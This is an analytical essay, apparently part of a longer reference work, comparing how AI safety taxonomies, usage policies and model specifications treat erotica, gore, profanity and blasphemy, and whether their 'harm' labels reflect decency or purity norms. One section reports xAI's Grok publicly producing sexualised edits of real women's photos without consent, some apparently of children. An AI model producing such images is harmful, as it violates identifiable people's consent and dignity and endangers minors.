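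A rule against encouraging a crime targets harm only to the extent that the law defining the crime does. Vidgen and colleagues listed prostitution and indecent exposure among sex-related crimes. The examples in *AILuminate* leave both out and include bestiality, which people condemn both for the animal's sake and as degrading. A moral norm can therefore enter a taxonomy through the criminal law, in wording that seems to be only about consequences.

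### A count of nine systems

Nine of the 17 taxonomies in the audit belong to general-purpose filters or tests. These are Llama Guard, AILuminate, OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, NVIDIA's Aegis, the research model WildGuard, and three from Google: the Perspective tool for scoring online comments, the ShieldGemma guard models and the Gemini safety filters. The other eight are mostly frameworks for child safety.

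The nine account for 84 of the 174 entries. Egal and Taskin coded 69 of the 84 as describing the model's output, one as describing the user's own state, and 14 as too vague to code. Their scheme suits a study of children's disclosures, but it is too coarse here because it gives erotica and nerve gas the same code. The table below therefore uses a coding made for this reference.

The audit also condenses some definitions and omits some entries. It shortens AILuminate's definition of sexual content to "Unacceptable responses concerning sexual content". It leaves out two of the six "harm types" defined in Google's paper *ShieldGemma* (2024), which cover gore and profanity. It also leaves out a "sexually explicit" attribute that Vidgen and colleagues list for Perspective. The table follows the original documents for OpenAI, Azure, AILuminate and ShieldGemma, and relies on the audit and on Vidgen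 and colleagues for the rest.

| System | Adult sexual content | Profanity | Gore | Insult to religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Yes: "erotica" | No | No | No |
| OpenAI moderation | Yes: "meant to arouse sexual excitement" | No | Yes: injury "in graphic detail" | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Yes: "sexual acts" | No | Within violence: "high gore" | No |
| AILuminate | Yes: "pornography", erotic chat | No | No | No |
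| Perspective | Name only | Yes: "obscene or profane language" | No | No |
| ShieldGemma | Yes: "lewd content" | Yes: "vulgar, profane, or inappropriate" | Yes: "gratuitous" | No |
| Gemini filters | Yes: "lewd content" | Within hate speech: "profane" | No | No |
| WildGuard | Name only | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Aegis | Yes: "erotic conversation" | Yes: "obscene or profane language" | Within violence: "vivid violent imagery" | No |

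All nine systems have an entry for adult sexual content, four cover profanity, four cover gore, and none has an entry for insults to religion. These counts include systems that place the topic under a wider heading. The audit's table alone gives eight for adult sexual content, three for profanity, two for gore and none for insults to religion, so the order of the first three depends partly on which documents one consults.

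A category's name alone is weak evidence of what the category covers. WildGuard's "Violence and Physical Harm" might cover instructions for an assault, a photograph of one, or both, and the audit found no published definition that settles which. Even "Sexual Content" is ambiguous, since Vidgen and colleagues note that the term mainly refers to pornography but sometimes includes sex crimes.

Several of the nine lists share wording, evidently because their drafters copy from one another or from common sources. The definition of sexual content that Vidgen and colleagues published, "responses that contain erotica", reappears word for word in Llama Guard. Perspective and Aegis define profanity in almost identical words, and ShieldGemma and the Gemini filters share the phrase about lewd content. The lists are therefore not independent judgments, and a norm that appears on all nine may reflect the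 decisions of a few people.

These taxonomies treat religion as a characteristic of people. OpenAI's and ShieldGemma's definitions of hate both list it alongside race and disability. These definitions can cover mockery of Hindus without covering a joke about the god Ganesh. No entry protects a deity, a scripture or a holy object, for reasons discussed under blasphemy below.

### Who is worse off

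Seven of the nine systems have a definition of adult sexual content, and none of these definitions mentions an injury. OpenAI's and ShieldGemma's mention arousal, which is an effect on the reader, but readers of erotica usually want it, and it doesn't obviously set back anyone's interests. The first of the three questions, whether a definition mentions an effect on someone, therefore has to be narrowed to whether it mentions an effect that is bad for that person.

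Aegis goes further and covers "encouragement of sexual activity". This is worded like a rule against encouraging self-harm, with sex in place of injury. AILuminate expressly allows a chatbot to encourage consensual sex. Advice to a married couple to make more time for sex might therefore be unsafe under Aegis and acceptable under AILuminate, and neither definition mentions an injury that would settle the difference.

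Perspective's definition of toxicity comes closest to identifying a victim of profanity. It covers rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. This is the kind of nuisance Feinberg weighed in his balancing test, and a forum loses something when its members leave. But Perspective's separate profanity attribute covers swear words and obscene language without mentioning any such effect. Perspective even counts "positive uses of curse words" as a mild form of toxicity. That might be reasonable on a newspaper's comment page, where swearing could drive other readers away, but a user who swears happily at a chatbot at home has no audience.

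The Gemini filters define hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". Hate speech is usually restricted because it injures the people it targets, but this definition also covers profanity that has no target to injure, such as swearing at a broken printer.

Gore is more complicated because the pictures show people who have been injured or appear to have been. OpenAI and Aegis define the entry by how graphic or vivid the depiction is, regardless of who sees it. ShieldGemma's entry covers content that is "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous". Shock is a form of offence, and "gratuitous" is a judgment about whether the depiction serves a purpose. But ShieldGemma's examples include identifiable victims of violent deaths, whose families have an obvious interest in who sees the bodies, and animal killings outside hunting, food processing or cultural practices. Of the four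 gore entries, only ShieldGemma's points to anyone who might be worse off.

Drafters can name an effect when they define the same subjects. KORA, a child-safety benchmark in the same audit, covers sexual material "beyond a child's developmental readiness" and output likely to cause a child intense or persistent fear. Each definition identifies a vulnerable person and a harm she might suffer. A researcher could test whether the material actually has that effect.

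The general-purpose definitions instead use words like "lewd", "obscene", "vulgar" and "profane". Moral foundations theory predicted that drafters who moralise purity would use such words, or would replace them with "harm" to persuade a wider audience. Here "harm" appears in the heading and "lewd" in the definition. This supports the theory only mildly, because the words are also ordinary legal vocabulary and a drafter can copy "lewd" from a statute without feeling disgust.

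Only a few definitions have exceptions. OpenAI excludes sex education and wellness, ShieldGemma permits medical and scientific terms, and its gore entry exempts violence shown in an educational or historical context. Exceptions for context suggest a decency norm more than a purity norm, but these depend on the content's purpose, not its audience. They allow an anatomical diagram for any viewer but don't cover a love story written to arouse, even when an adult requests it.

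Most of these lists therefore leave whoever installs the filter to decide whether the rule would still apply when the only person involved is a consenting adult. OpenAI's *Moderation* tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Azure's lowest level is for content that is "harmless for all target audiences, including children", so its scale starts from what a child may see. Only AILuminate deals with the adult audience directly.

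### How MLCommons classified erotica

Vidgen and colleagues drew up 13 hazard categories for version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and wrote tests for seven of them. Sexual content was one of the six without tests. The benchmark assumed a single use case, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, so sexual content can't have been included on the grounds that the expected users were children.

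It is also hard to see how erotica met the criteria for the list. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to categories where the response causes a harm widely recognised as illegal, or poses heightened risks to society or to individuals. Their own notes on sex-related crimes exclude obtaining pornography made by consenting adults, because the international community doesn't widely recognise this as a crime. Erotica would then have to qualify by posing heightened risks. They illustrate such risks with election misinformation, indiscriminate weapons and the exposure of private information, but don't say what risks erotica poses.

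An appendix to the same paper compares the taxonomy with 17 others, and its last column lists their categories that had no counterpart in the tested part of version 0.5. Eleven of the 17 have some form of adult or sexual content in that column. Four have profanity there: Perspective, Google's filters for its older PaLM models, and the products of two companies, ActiveFence and Writer. Salesforce's filter also has a profanity category, but Vidgen and colleagues matched it to hate. The PaLM filters also have an unmatched category called "Religion & Belief". The working group planned to review the unmatched categories for the next version, AILuminate, which tests sexual content but has no entry for profanity or religion.

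Gore is missing for the more practical reason that MLCommons was testing text. Vidgen and colleagues expected that other media might need additional categories such as graphic violence. This treats gore as a problem of images, which makes more sense if the worry is the shock of seeing a body than if the worry is that any portrayal of mutilation degrades the person who reads or sees it.

AILuminate has two optional "contextual" hazard categories, sexual content and specialised advice. MLCommons recommends the other ten, which cover physical and nonphysical hazards, as a minimum for every region. Its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, uses the same grouping. The later version 1.1 still has 12 categories, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes as hazards that arise directly from the content of the response.

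The option to leave out the rule on sexual content is the best evidence in any of the taxonomies against reading the erotica entry as a purity norm. Someone who thinks pornography degrades its reader has no reason to drop the rule for adult customers who want pornography. MLCommons's example of an application where the rule matters is one aimed at children.

Other parts of the standard, however, suggest a purity norm. For crimes, annotators must consider both the user's intention and how much the response adds to common knowledge, and generic information is acceptable unless the user shows malice. For erotica, neither factor matters, so a single pornographic passage breaks the rule whatever the reason for it. By the comparison proposed earlier, a flat ban on erotica alongside graduated rules for violence is evidence of a purity norm, though weak evidence here because the ban is optional.

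The tests also fit erotica badly. The results page describes the simulated user as someone with "malicious intent or intent to self-harm", which poorly describes an adult who asks for a sex scene. Each category supplies 1,000 of the 12,000 prompts in the official set, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of responses that break the standard. Unless someone has removed the category that covers pornography, a pornographic answer lowers the grade as much as one that helps make nerve gas.

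### Government lists and company lists

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) allows a partial check of whether erotica and gore are on these lists because governments identified them as dangers of AI. The paper analyzes 24 documents line by line: eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies that build large models. It extracts 314 detailed risks and groups them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. "Sexual Content" is one of the 16, under the top-level heading "Content Safety Risks".

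The researchers grouped the company documents into 13 sets. Twelve sets mention what the researchers call monetised sexual content, and twelve mention child sexual abuse. Only two, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu, mention offensive language. Only one, from the image-generation company Stability AI, explicitly mentions non-consensual nudity, where the victim is easiest to identify.

That last contrast probably exaggerates the companies' indifference. The count includes only explicit mentions, and a company that prohibits harassment and violations of privacy may think it has already covered fake nudes. Most of the companies were also mainly producing text when they wrote these policies. Still, the count shows that in 2024 companies normally mentioned sexual content in their rules but seldom singled out the kind that wrongs an identifiable person.

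The government documents overlap much less. The paper gives the number of categories common to all three jurisdictions as seven but lists ten, including automated decisions, privacy, discrimination and unfair market practices. Neither sexual content nor gore is among them, though the American document, a 2023 executive order that the next president revoked in January 2025, mentioned the broader categories of sexual content and violence. The companies generally listed more risks than the governments did.

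This makes it less likely that AI companies list erotica because AI regulators everywhere require it, but it doesn't show that the companies are acting on their own moral views. The study covered rules on AI and data protection, and governments mostly regulate pornography through other laws, such as those on obscenity and age limits. Companies also answer to app stores, advertisers and payment firms, whose rules the study did not cover.

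Google defines profanity as a harm type in ShieldGemma and includes it in a Gemini filter, yet the researchers found no rule against offensive language in any of Google's policies for users. Google thus seems to regard swearing as Turiel would, as a convention that customers may want to enforce in some settings. OpenAI may be starting to treat gore the same way, since its 2023 usage policy covered depictions of violence and its 2024 policy dropped the category.

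### Whether "harm" is only an engineering label

An engineer might reply that this reads too much into a heading. A filter needs a name for the things a customer may want to block, and the industry happened to settle on "harm categories". On this view, "harm" has no more moral content than "spam", and nobody at Microsoft or Google believes that a love scene injures people.

In some of the taxonomies, "risk" and "harm" mean roughly "something on somebody's list". The PaLM filters had categories for health, finance, politics and legal matters as well as religion, and it isn't plausible that Google considered finance a form of injury. The moderation company Hive has a category for gibberish. Azure's list of harm categories now includes "Task Adherence", which detects when an AI agent uses the wrong tool for its instructions. AIR 2024 includes damage to state interests and to national unity among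 its 314 risks because Chinese policies forbid them, although it describes the pressure to avoid such content as censorship.

Vidgen and colleagues define a hazard as a "source or situation with a potential for harm", and harm as a negative event or social development "entailing value damage or loss to people". They took both definitions from an engineering standard, so a hazard in the engineering sense must be able to cause someone a loss. An entry for gibberish would not meet this requirement, and an entry for erotica meets it only if someone can say what the loss is.

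"Value damage" is vague enough that it might cover erotica. It could mean the loss of something valuable, which is close to harm in the ordinary sense. If it can also mean damage to people's values, then erotica harms anyone whose values it violates, and the definition lets in the moral judgments that Mill wanted to keep out. Vidgen and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend. MLCommons has since become more cautious in its technical paper on AILuminate, which disclaims any assessment of the risk of actual harm. It is less cautious on its website, where it says that the benchmark evaluates "the level of potential harm".

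OpenAI's documentation is similarly divided. Its advice to treat scores as signals and its warning that a refusal can be flagged merely for discussing harmful content both fit the engineering view. Yet OpenAI defines the field "flagged" as true when its model classifies content as "potentially harmful". The worked example on the same page is a still from a war film. The model scores it 0.86 for violence and flags it, although its score of 0.38 for graphic violence doesn't count as a violation. Taken literally, the definition implies that a still from an ordinary war film is potentially harmful to somebody.

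Azure offers the clearest test because it assigns numbers to content in each category. Microsoft says Azure uses harm categories to flag "objectionable content", which suggests offence. But it also says the severity level, from 0 to 7, is meant to indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". If so, the numbers should rise with the damage the content might do.

Microsoft's severity levels don't seem to reflect how dangerous content is across categories. One example at level 5 of the sexual scale is a narrator's statement that a couple reached orgasm together. An example at level 5 of the violence scale advises the reader to travel to another state and shoot a stranger, with a tip on how to avoid getting caught. A claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and does children no harm is rated level 2. On any ordinary understanding of consequences, the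 sexual example is the least dangerous of the three, but Microsoft rates it as highly as the advice on murder.

Microsoft doesn't state that a 5 for sex equals a 5 for violence. The levels may only rank content within each category, and a developer might set a different threshold for each. Alternatively, the consequences may be those for the business. A bank would be badly embarrassed if its chatbot produced the sentence about the couple, perhaps more than if it defended smacking. This reading fits the numbers well, and it makes "harm category" mean a category of things that could hurt the business's reputation. But the ranking then depends on what the bank's customers find shocking, so the scale will reflect their norms of decency and purity, whatever the engineers believe.

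Google's ShieldGemma paper lists profanity among its six types of harm, together with terrorism and instructions for suicide. But its entry on profanity uses the word "inappropriate", and the paper says that safety policies specify the characteristics of "harmful or inappropriate content", which would have been a more accurate description of the list.

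## What usage policies and model specifications say, and the reasons given

People who draft hazard taxonomies seldom give their reasons. Usage policies and model specifications have a wider audience of customers, reporters and regulators, so their drafters explain more and revise the text in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their rules several times since 2023. Both restrict explicit sex scenes between consenting adults, but in different kinds of documents and with different exceptions.

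### Anthropic's rules on sex and gore

When Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect in September 2023, it had separate headings for "psychologically or emotionally harmful content" and "sexually explicit content". The first covered self-harm and humiliating or harassing people. The second banned pornography and erotic chats without giving a reason. The policy had no entry for gore.

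It gained one in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), among the items on psychological and emotional harm. Anthropic has since replaced that version too. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of the current *Usage Policy*.

| In effect from | Banned sexual content | Banned gore and violence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pornography, content "meant for sexual gratification", erotic chats | Describing or encouraging violent acts; nothing on gore |
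| June 2024 | Depicting or requesting sex acts; fetishes and fantasies; incest and bestiality; erotic chats | Promoting, trivialising or depicting "graphic violence or gratuitous gore"; gory content inspired by real violence |
| November 2026 | The same four items | Promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence or gore |

Anthropic's rules on violence and sex have moved in opposite directions. In 2024 Anthropic banned depictions of graphic violence. It now bans only promoting, trivialising or glorifying it, so the rule depends more on a piece's attitude to violence than on what the piece shows. The rule on sex once referred to the purpose of the content, but since 2024 any depiction of a sex act has been enough to break it. Read literally, the current policy lets a novelist describe a soldier's death in detail, provided the novelist doesn't glorify or trivialise it, but doesn't let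 the novelist depict the soldier having sex with a spouse.

Anthropic states that its whole usage policy exists to prevent "real-world harm". Most of the policy's 15 universal headings name an activity that injures or wrongs somebody, such as compromising children's safety. The last heading, "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content", names only a kind of content. Non-consensual intimate imagery has its own entry under cruel, abusive and psychologically harmful conduct. Although it bans both, the policy therefore distinguishes a sexual image that wrongs someone from a sex scene about invented people.

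Other parts of the policy make exceptions for consent and fiction. Anthropic permits tracking that people have agreed to, and its rule against impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The rule on sex has no exceptions. It also covers anyone who would "facilitate, promote, or depict incest or bestiality", so an adaptation of *Oedipus Rex* would seem to break it, although Anthropic presumably doesn't want to enforce the rule against such a work.

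Banning sexual content outright while treating violence more flexibly would suggest a purity norm. Anthropic's policy fits that pattern better than AILuminate does, because customers can't leave out the sexual content category. The ban applies to "all users and use cases", including a romance publisher whose adult editors use Claude to tidy up a manuscript. But Anthropic might have decided that it doesn't want to be in the erotica business, which it could do without believing that erotica is degrading.

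Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, lets operators and users adjust how Claude handles these subjects. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change its default behaviour within the limits of the usage policy. For example, an operator can ask for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product, though Claude should still use judgment if the user appears to be a minor. Users can ask Claude to swear. Sexual material involving children is among the few things that nobody can permit.

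Erotica for adults is not among those absolute prohibitions, but operators can't enable it because they must follow the usage policy. Anthropic could therefore permit it by amending a few lines of that policy, without changing its list of things Claude must never do.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, the sexual exploitation of anyone under 18, and exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content. Each prohibition concerns someone who could be wronged or hurt. The policies have no entry for erotica between adults, gore as such or swearing.

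OpenAI restricts erotica in its Model Spec instead. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model not to produce "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content, meaning anything inappropriate in a professional conversation. The examples were erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. This was a decency norm, because content could violate it by being unsuited to a professional setting, even if it hurt nobody. That standard was also an odd choice for a product that people use at home.

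In February 2025 OpenAI replaced it with three classes of content, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Prohibited" content is sexual content involving minors. "Restricted" content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. "Sensitive" content, which includes erotica and gore, is acceptable in some contexts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against "real harm".

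The October 2025 version assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a Root rule during a conversation. Only OpenAI can change a System rule, for instance for a particular product or age group. Users can explicitly override a User rule, and a hint is enough to override a Guideline. The rule against hateful content about protected groups is a Root rule, and "Don't respond with erotica or gore" is a System rule. The rule against gratuitous abuse is a User rule, so people can ask the model to insult them. Swearing is covered by a Guideline, which someone can override just by asking for a realistic pirate, so OpenAI, like Google, treats swearing as a convention.

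Root and System had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI put Root above System, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The change gave the company a way to permit erotica for adults while keeping its rules on weapons fixed.

The specifics of the erotica rule also suggest decency more than purity. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write one but leave out the explicit details. Someone who thought the subject degrading would object to the story even without those details. The rule has exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. The model may also translate or correct sensitive material that the user supplies, on the grounds that a person who already has the material runs little extra risk. That reason concerns consequences, and someone who saw erotica as a contaminant would still object.

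In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI reports that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it is exploring one for erotica and gore. It promises to take a hard line against "potentially harmful uses like sexual deepfakes and revenge porn". These examples suggest that OpenAI doesn't consider erotic fiction written for adults harmful.

OpenAI nevertheless keeps the rule in a part of the Spec that its March 2026 article described as addressing "concrete real-world safety risks". The article also gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first demands an ethical justification. Because tobacco kills many of its users, a company that ranked requests only by expected injury would surely worry more about the tobacco plan than about the request involving the couple on the train.

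OpenAI reorganised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including harm minimisation. Another value, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Decency norms therefore have a place outside harm, and OpenAI could put its rule on erotica there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on erotica would be surprising.

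OpenAI puts the decency norm in its rules for the model, while Anthropic puts it in its rules for the customer. Anthropic's policy forbids people to "request" sex acts, so a user breaks it by asking for a scene that depicts them. A user who asks ChatGPT for the same scene breaks no rule about sex, but would break the rule against circumventing safeguards by tricking the model into writing it. By forbidding the request, Anthropic judges the customer's conduct as well as setting limits on its own product.

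OpenAI's arrangement can confuse people who read only one of the documents. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a customer asks what counts as erotica if the company has announced that it will allow erotica but the model answers that it never will.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and would allow erotica for verified adults. Inferse's *OpenAI Allows Mature Content on ChatGPT for Verified Adult Users Starting December* (2025) reported that the change would follow new safety tools and age checks. After an outcry, Altman added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

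That remark is hard to reconcile with the view that erotica harms the adults who read it, because a company can keep a dangerous product off the market without being the moral police. It implies that, for adults, the old rule was a matter of morality or propriety. The comparison with films implies a decency norm that depends on the audience and is justified mainly by the need to protect children.

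OpenAI did not launch the project in December. It first moved the date to early 2026, then postponed again to prioritize other work. By September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), the project had no launch date and users who asked for erotica still faced the existing restrictions.

Dyadic morality predicted that a ban on erotica would loosen once a company trusted its age checks. OpenAI's plan to loosen its ban fits that prediction. Its failure to carry out the plan doesn't refute the prediction, because the company may not trust the checks yet, may fear bad publicity, or may have better uses for its engineers.

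### Grok and the missing consent

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more permissive line. In August 2025 it gave its chatbot Grok an image and video generator with a setting called "spicy", which allowed partial nudity. Grok also answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Around the new year, users began replying to women's photographs with instructions to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children.

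Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, California's attorney general opened one into xAI, and the European Commission started formal proceedings. X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes.

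Many of these images would have passed an ordinary decency rule, since a bikini is acceptable on a beach and in most newspapers. They were wrong because someone had used a particular woman's photograph to make her a sexual spectacle without her agreement. The explicit scene between invented lovers breaks the decency rule, but it involves no real person whose consent is missing. A rule about consent would therefore prohibit the bikini images and allow the love scene.

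Officials mostly complained about consent and about children. Even in Indonesia, which has a broad law against pornography, the communications minister described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a violation of human rights and dignity. Musk made the same distinction when he defended Grok, saying its adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Like Altman, he appealed to the standard of R-rated films.

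The scandal is therefore a poor argument for banning erotica in general. But it gives companies a practical reason for caution, because a system that can draw nude adults can also make a nude image from a neighbour's photograph unless its makers prevent it. This reason is much stronger for images than for stories, although a story that names a real person can also humiliate her.

### What the law asks for

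Some restrictions follow from law, but a legal reason isn't always a harm reason. In the United States, the Supreme Court defined obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- It depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
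- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In a US obscenity case, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the work hurt anybody. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, the Supreme Court let states restrict obscene films even in cinemas that admit only consenting adults. It cited the quality of life and the "tone of commerce" in city centres, and allowed legislatures to act on unprovable assumptions about harm. This is closer to Devlin's view that the law may enforce shared morals than to Mill's view that it may only prevent harm to others. A company that bans obscene material to obey the law may therefore be passing on a decency norm, even if its own employees don't share it.

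Obscenity law still explains only a small part of the companies' rules. American bookshops lawfully sell much explicit fiction, and the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state can't punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. OpenAI's exceptions for scientific, historical and artistic contexts resemble the last *Miller* condition, but its rule covers much that no American court would call obscene.

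Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is easier to describe as a harm law. Its most serious tier of content harmful to children covers pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that allow such content must use effective age checks to keep children away from it. Graphic depictions of serious injury belong to a lower tier. The Act doesn't stop a consenting adult from viewing any of this material alone, as one would expect of a measure to protect children. Whether the material injures children is a separate question, discussed below.

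The Act's definition of pornography for this purpose excludes material that consists only of text. Parliament evidently considered pictures and videos the danger, or at least the part worth regulating. A chatbot company that refuses to write an erotic story for an adult can't cite this category as its reason.

American states have moved in a similar direction. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall well below that threshold.

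### Reputation, app stores and payment firms

OpenAI gives a commercial reason for some of its rules. It wants protection from legal and reputational harm to maintain its "license to operate". If an explicit ChatGPT story appears on a front page and millions of people find it disgusting, OpenAI is harmed even if the user who asked for the story enjoyed it.

The reputational reason would therefore apply even if no user or third party were injured. In a country where most people didn't mind erotica but were appalled by jokes about the king, the same goal would lead to a policy that allowed erotica and restricted those jokes.

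Other companies, such as Apple, apply pressure more directly. Apple has for years banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" from its App Store, and an AI company that wants its app on iPhones has to respect the ban. This is another decency norm under a safety heading, since it appears in the "Safety" part of Apple's review guidelines, under "Objectionable Content", together with material that is in exceptionally poor taste or "just plain creepy". AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026) describes a newer rule, from October, against apps that create non-consensual adult imagery and disguise themselves to get through review. That rule protects identifiable people, while the older ban also covers material in which everyone is imaginary.

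Payment firms can be stricter still. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid large numbers of adult games under pressure from payment processors, after an Australian campaign group had written to the firms about games that depicted rape and incest. The characters were fictional, but the campaigners argued that such games encourage violence against women, which is a claim about harm. A shop that fears losing its card payments has to comply whether or not that claim is true. Buyers of adult material also dispute an unusually large number of charges, which gives payment firms a financial reason for caution that is unrelated to purity.

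AI companies seldom state how much these pressures affect a particular rule. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites app stores or card networks as the reason for restricting erotica. The commercial explanation is plausible for both, but it is inferred from their incentives, and neither company has confirmed it.

### A precaution for children

A defender of the restrictions can accept all of this and still hold that the underlying reason is harm. A chatbot can't see who is typing, and teenagers lie about their age, borrow their parents' accounts and share tablets with older brothers. If ten million teenagers use a chatbot and its age check misclassifies one in twenty as an adult, half a million of them could reach the adult setting. An erotic chat also differs from a novel kept out of a child's reach, because the chatbot responds to the child and adapts to what he writes. If an error has serious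 results for a child, and a general ban means only that adults have to find erotica elsewhere, the ban looks prudent.

This argument can justify a rule with no exception for consenting adults, and it doesn't appeal to purity. It also best explains what OpenAI has done. The company's usage policy treats both graphic sex and graphic violence as unsuitable for minors, and the October 2025 Spec restricts erotica and extreme gore at the same level. OpenAI planned to relax the rule when it could verify ages. In the meantime it has written separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes as grounded in developmental science. Those principles rule out sexualised or violent immersive roleplay.

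The risk that children might gain access explains Anthropic's policy less well. If that were the reason, one would expect Anthropic to treat a detailed description of mutilation about as strictly as a detailed sex scene, but it bans the sex scene outright and the mutilation only if the writer promotes, trivialises or glorifies it. The risk to children also doesn't explain why the ban covers the romance publisher's editors, whose employer knows how old they are.

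Anthropic already runs verification programmes through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards in work that could be dangerous if misused, but it has no such programme for novelists. These programmes weaken a reply Anthropic could make, that it has no practical way to check every business customer. Erotica may bring too little money or public benefit to justify the trouble, which would be a sensible business reason but a different one from protecting children.

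## Blasphemy and desecration in policies, laws and incidents

All nine general-purpose lists compared earlier include sexual content, but none includes insults to religion. The 12 categories in *AILuminate* include defamation, privacy and intellectual property, but none covers deities, scriptures, flags or corpses.

Vidgen and colleagues give some of the reasoning behind this in the taxonomy that preceded *AILuminate*. They exclude from violent crime damage to institutions, harm to abstract concepts such as capitalism, and harm that "cannot actually occur", such as violence against fictional characters or historical figures. They were writing about violence rather than mockery, but a drafter who applied the same reasoning to blasphemy would find no victim, because a chatbot can't injure God, and Muhammad and the Buddha are historical figures. Vidgen and colleagues designed the benchmark for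 Western Europe and North America, and warned that its categories might not suit other languages.

Religion still affects AI policies in other ways. Rules against hate protect believers, companies obey local blasphemy laws, and some filters treat religion as a sensitive topic and leave the decision to whoever deploys the model.

Hate rules are the most common of these. Vidgen and colleagues base their rule on the characteristics that discrimination law protects, with Muslims as the example for religion. It covers threats, exclusion and demeaning remarks about people. A chatbot breaks the rule by calling Muslims stupid, but probably not by calling the Quran badly written.

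### From insulted beliefs to injured believers

Diplomats spent more than a decade arguing over this distinction. From 1999, Pakistan and other Muslim-majority states sponsored United Nations resolutions against the "defamation of religions". Critics replied that human rights belong to people rather than religions, and that governments were using the idea against dissenters and minorities. Support shrank, and in 2010 the Human Rights Council passed the resolution by only 20 votes to 17.

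In March 2011 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 16/18 without a vote. The resolution dropped the phrase "defamation of religions" and instead addressed intolerance, discrimination and violence against persons because of their religion or belief. The only speech it asks states to criminalize is incitement to imminent violence. Hate categories in AI taxonomies protect the same people but forbid much more, since a demeaning remark can violate them even when no violence is likely.

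An insult to a belief can still harm believers. A cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban may persuade viewers that Muslims are terrorists, and it may also start a riot in which people die. These are claims about consequences, which may be true in some cases and false in others.

If the risk of riots justifies a ban, the religion with the most violent defenders gets the most protection. Denmark abolished its blasphemy law in 2017. In December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, it made the improper treatment of important religious texts a crime, mainly on grounds of national security, to protect people from those whom the burnings enraged. The Human Rights Council had taken a similar step in July 2023, when it condemned the desecration of the Quran in a resolution about incitement and religious hatred.

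### Whether the insult is itself an injury

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood thought that both sides of this debate had misunderstood what many Muslims felt. Her 2009 essay *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* discussed the 12 cartoons that the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published in 2005. In her account, many devout Muslims try to live as Muhammad did, down to how they dress, eat and speak, until the relationship with him becomes part of who they are. Mockery of him injures that relationship, she wrote, but commentators mostly took the protests to be about a religious ban on images or about racism. She traced the misunderstanding to a largely Protestant idea of religion as a set of propositions that a person accepts or rejects.

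If Mahmood is right, the injury may be more than offence, because people have an interest in the relationships they build their lives around. But she doubted that courts could repair this kind of injury, partly because the law of a secular state reflects the sensibilities of its majority.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a good liberal reply in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), especially because he supports laws against hate speech. He argues that these laws should protect a person's standing as an equal member of society. A poster demanding that Muslims leave the country attacks that standing, but a pamphlet calling Muhammad a fraud does not, however much it hurts, because someone can despise a creed and still treat its followers as equals.

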